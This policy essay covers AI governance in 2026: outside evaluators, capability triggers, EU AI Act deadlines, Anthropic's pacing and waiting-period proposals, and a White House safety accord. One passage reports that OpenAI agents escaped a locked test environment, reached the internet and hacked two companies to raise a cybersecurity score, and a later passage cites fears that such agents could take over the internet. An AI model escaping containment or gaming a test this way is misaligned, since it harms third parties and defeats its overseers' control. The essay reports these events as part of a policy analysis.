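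METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is a good test of what standing capacity can achieve. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. In November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. It could do this so soon because it already had experienced staff and years of practice in measuring AI systems, whereas a team that began hiring in September would probably still have been recruiting.

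METR could report its findings but had no power to stop anything. Evaluators are of limited use unless someone with authority has agreed to act on what they find.

If a breakthrough comes next year, existing evaluators can start testing at once, though they will be too few to examine every new model. In a winter, they would have fewer new models to test but could still study older ones that remained in use. A government could also hire more evaluators cheaply as companies laid off staff. Suppose it kept 100 evaluators at $300,000 each a year, an invented but generous figure. Ten quiet years would cost $300 million, about what the four largest cloud companies were spending every three hours in 2026. The greater danger is that a finance ministry would close the team to save money.

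### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

A trigger is an observable event, specified in advance, that leads to a review or stronger safeguards. The best-known examples are the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks. A company names a dangerous ability, chooses tests for it, and states which safeguards it will have in place if a model reaches a given level of that ability.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows the full sequence, from threshold to test to safeguards. Its framework required stronger protection for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make biological or chemical weapons. In one test, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the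 model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and made it harder to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The threshold worked because the response to reaching it had been decided before the test. But the company that wrote the rule also ran the test, judged the result and could change the rule. In early 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its promise not to train a model unless adequate safeguards were already in place.

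Anthropic's newer threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress through automated AI research, is harder to apply because METR's interval for the speedup ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already reached the threshold if only the top of the interval must pass 2, but was some way off if the bottom must pass it too. In 2025 the company chose the safer course when it was uncertain, and whoever writes a trigger should say beforehand whether the company will do so again.

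A trigger also has to leave time to respond. If an ability doubles every d days and a safeguard takes L days to prepare, then

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(L/d)

Suppose AI agents become dangerous at a time horizon of 200 hours and the safeguard takes a year to put in place. With a doubling time of 131 days, METR's figure for the period since 2023, the trigger has to be set at about 29 hours. With the 89-day figure for the period since 2024, it has to be set at about 12 hours. If evaluators test only every three months, they have to add up to three months to the safeguard's lead time, which lowers the trigger further. A trigger set at the dangerous level works only for safeguards that are ready to switch on.

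### Whether crossing a threshold changes anything

Sarma and colleagues are wary of treating indicators as "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated tests designed to last for years, but policy didn't change dramatically after any single milestone. They argue that the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute its significance when a model crosses it, and that the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They think indicators are more useful for regular reviews and for giving people a common vocabulary.

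However, the milestones they mention are weak evidence against triggers, because no government had promised to act if AI passed a bar exam. Anthropic did act on a promise it had made.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier 2026) recommends that public bodies tighten access controls, start an independent review, increase human oversight or suspend use when they observe a specified capability, pattern of incidents or sign of misuse, without waiting for a new decision. It also recommends a full review of the rules every three or six months. Xavier designed the scheme to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but has not tested it on a real institution.

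The two positions are closer than they look, because Sarma and colleagues also want concrete triggers, though for reassessing plans. They suggest that planners revise any assumption of a long timeline when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Greenblatt's results suggest that AI has already met the first condition for software that is easy to check. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August, which is well short of the second condition, though the estimate measures something slightly different.

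An automatic response makes most sense when it imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, such as recording more of what a model does or limiting who can use it. Few governments would let a test score automatically trigger a burdensome law, and they probably shouldn't, since a single test can be wrong.

In 2026 an incident had more effect on policy than any test score. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its own training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, began to talk about pacing AI development. Incidents persuade people because nobody has to argue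 about whether the danger is real, but a steward who relies on them takes the risk that the first one could do serious harm.

Triggers work well in an AI winter because they don't require safeguards for abilities that never arrive. They also work when progress is fast but steady, if the warning level is set far enough below the dangerous level. They would work worst if a single training run took a model past both levels, because the warning would come too late to prepare.

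### The European Union's moving deadlines

Legislators usually choose dates instead of triggers. The EU's AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions. The rules require developers to manage their systems' risks, document the systems and allow for human oversight. For AI built into products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices, the date was 2 August 2027.

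In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The rules would apply some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for products. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states made those two dates fixed deadlines, which delayed the rules by 16 months and one year respectively.

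The practical reason was that Europe's standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and several countries hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. There was also political pressure. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes the package as deregulation in response to growing geopolitical competition. Both explanations can be true, since governments that worry about falling behind the United States and China have less reason to hurry their standards bodies.

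The Commission's first version contained a trigger that depended on how ready the regulators were. Under such a rule, slow work on standards delays the law however fast AI advances. That is reasonable for a rule about hiring software, because a company can't follow a standard that doesn't exist, but it would be a poor model for rules about dangerous capabilities.

In mid-2024, before the delay, Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and other experts in two rounds. The panel agreed that whether AI law stays useful will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its technical details or scope. The sample was small and included very few people from industry. Still, the delay fits the panel's view, because legislators wrote the rules in time but implementation fell behind.

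The duties for developers of general-purpose models kept their date of August 2025, so the EU could rely on those duties if a breakthrough came in 2027, when its high-risk rules would not yet apply. In a winter, fixed dates have an advantage over triggers, because employers and banks already use AI for decisions about people, and those decisions can be unfair even if the technology never improves again.

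### The 2026 calls to slow down

Standing capacity and triggers help the people overseeing AI respond to it however fast it advances. Pacing means slowing AI development, by law or agreement, so that safeguards can keep up.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that they didn't ask anyone to change the pace yet. They asked for standing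 capacity, which people could support even if they disagreed about timelines.

In early September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei's essay came out on 12 September. He had two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei proposed three steps:

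1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, so that others can verify what it does.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He also said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling more dangerous ones. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A useful test for any proposed delay is whether somebody has a plan for the extra time, since the delay does no good without one.

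Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

### How a waiting period would work

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Amodei still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

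The most specific proposal would require a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

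A waiting period between generations of models has little effect while AI advances slowly and the most effect when it advances fastest. If a company takes 120 days to produce each generation, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a 90-day wait by at most 75%. If AI research sped up so much that a generation took only 10 days, 36 generations could follow one another in a year without a wait, each built with the help of the last. A 14-day wait would slow this feedback loop to 15 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to fewer than four.

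This depends on each generation of models needing help from the one before. A company could keep using its older models during the wait. It would also have to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. Safety research isn't covered, but methods for making a model more reliable often make it more capable too.

Häggström (2026), a mathematician who wants AI companies to stop, soon criticized the offer of a 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits would come close to the year or two that Amodei wanted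 in September.

Anthropic has a commercial reason for the shorter period. Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) quotes Amodei arguing that even six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company is unlikely to wait 90 days after every new model unless its competitors must do the same.

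### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. David Sacks, a former Trump official and technology investor, made this accusation in September. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Berkowitz). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan was received coolly outside Anthropic.

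Anthropic partly met the challenge by delaying a model and accepting a wait, though both were short. A waiting period burdens Anthropic more than a start-up because it applies only to a company that has just trained a leading model. Audits and risk assessments, however, cost a small developer a larger share of its income. Legislators could therefore keep the waiting period and exempt small developers from much of the rest.

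Amodei, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also argues that states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and that a company that obeys a federal law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. This is less protection than an industry seeking favourable rules might want. Mowshowitz supports both points but thinks the plan as a whole is far too weak for the danger.

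A separate objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. This objection concerns who should set the pace, so a public regulator could adopt the 90-day wait without accepting Anthropic's judgement on when to lift it.

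### Trust, verification and China

Companies that would all prefer a slower race may still be unable to slow down. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described in July. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would solve it by making slowing down the better choice in every case.

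A company can't easily impose such a penalty on a competitor. Agreements between competitors to hold back products can also break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. The agreement that the state lawmakers requested could therefore get the companies into legal trouble unless a government approved it.

A penalty also requires somebody to detect cheating. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company's researchers have used a new model during its 14-day wait. An evaluator inside the company could check records of internal use, which is why Amodei's first step comes before any limit on speed. The evaluator can't detect cheating reliably if the company chooses which records to provide.

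No such evaluators work inside Chinese companies, and Berkowitz found no similar change of mind there. Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead were nine months, six 60-day waits would more than use it up. Democracies could slow down by more than this if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too, but by less if the lead is smaller than Americans believe.

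Amodei and Mowshowitz both want tighter controls on chip exports, which could slow Chinese developers without their agreement and give American ones more time. But export controls may make China less willing to negotiate, and they push it to develop its own chips. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline that the United States and China have set up for AI incidents. A hotline requires much less trust than a limit on the pace of AI development, because neither country has to give anything up to use it.

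If a breakthrough comes next year, pacing is the only one of these approaches that could give people more time to prepare, and a 14-day rule would add little. A law with a longer wait would be more useful, but Congress would have to pass it first. In a technical plateau, a waiting period would impose almost no burden because no new models would trigger it. In a crash, a company that needed a better model to survive would have a strong reason to abandon a voluntary wait, and it would be hard to persuade legislators to restrain an industry that had apparently stopped by itself.

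### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The signatories left open the possibility of turning the promises into law (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Basu summarises the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

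The accord had no dates at first. A government task force began work in October and told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December, the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

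| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire outside auditors |
| 31 January 2027 | Write standards for its internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set up an independent committee to review whether it is keeping to the accord |

These dates are close enough for the public to check whether the companies meet them. In January, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is, which they couldn't do with a general promise to be careful. Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract, although there are few experienced AI auditors and six companies will want them at once.

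The auditors' role is less clear. They are due a month before the standards they would apply to a company, and the signatories haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls must monitor. The companies also choose their own auditors. Congress created a public regulator for accounting firms after WorldCom because auditors had been too close to the companies that paid them, and the accord has the same weakness. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a deadline carries no penalty.

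The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, and none of the four goals covers what a company must do if its auditor finds a dangerous model. If a breakthrough came in spring 2027, the auditors would have had a few months to learn how the companies work. They might give the government earlier warning, but the response would still depend on the company's goodwill or on emergency powers. In an AI winter, a company short of money could dismiss its auditors without breaking any law. Congress could prevent that by making the audits compulsory while the companies can still easily afford them, and it would meet less resistance from firms that had already hired auditors.
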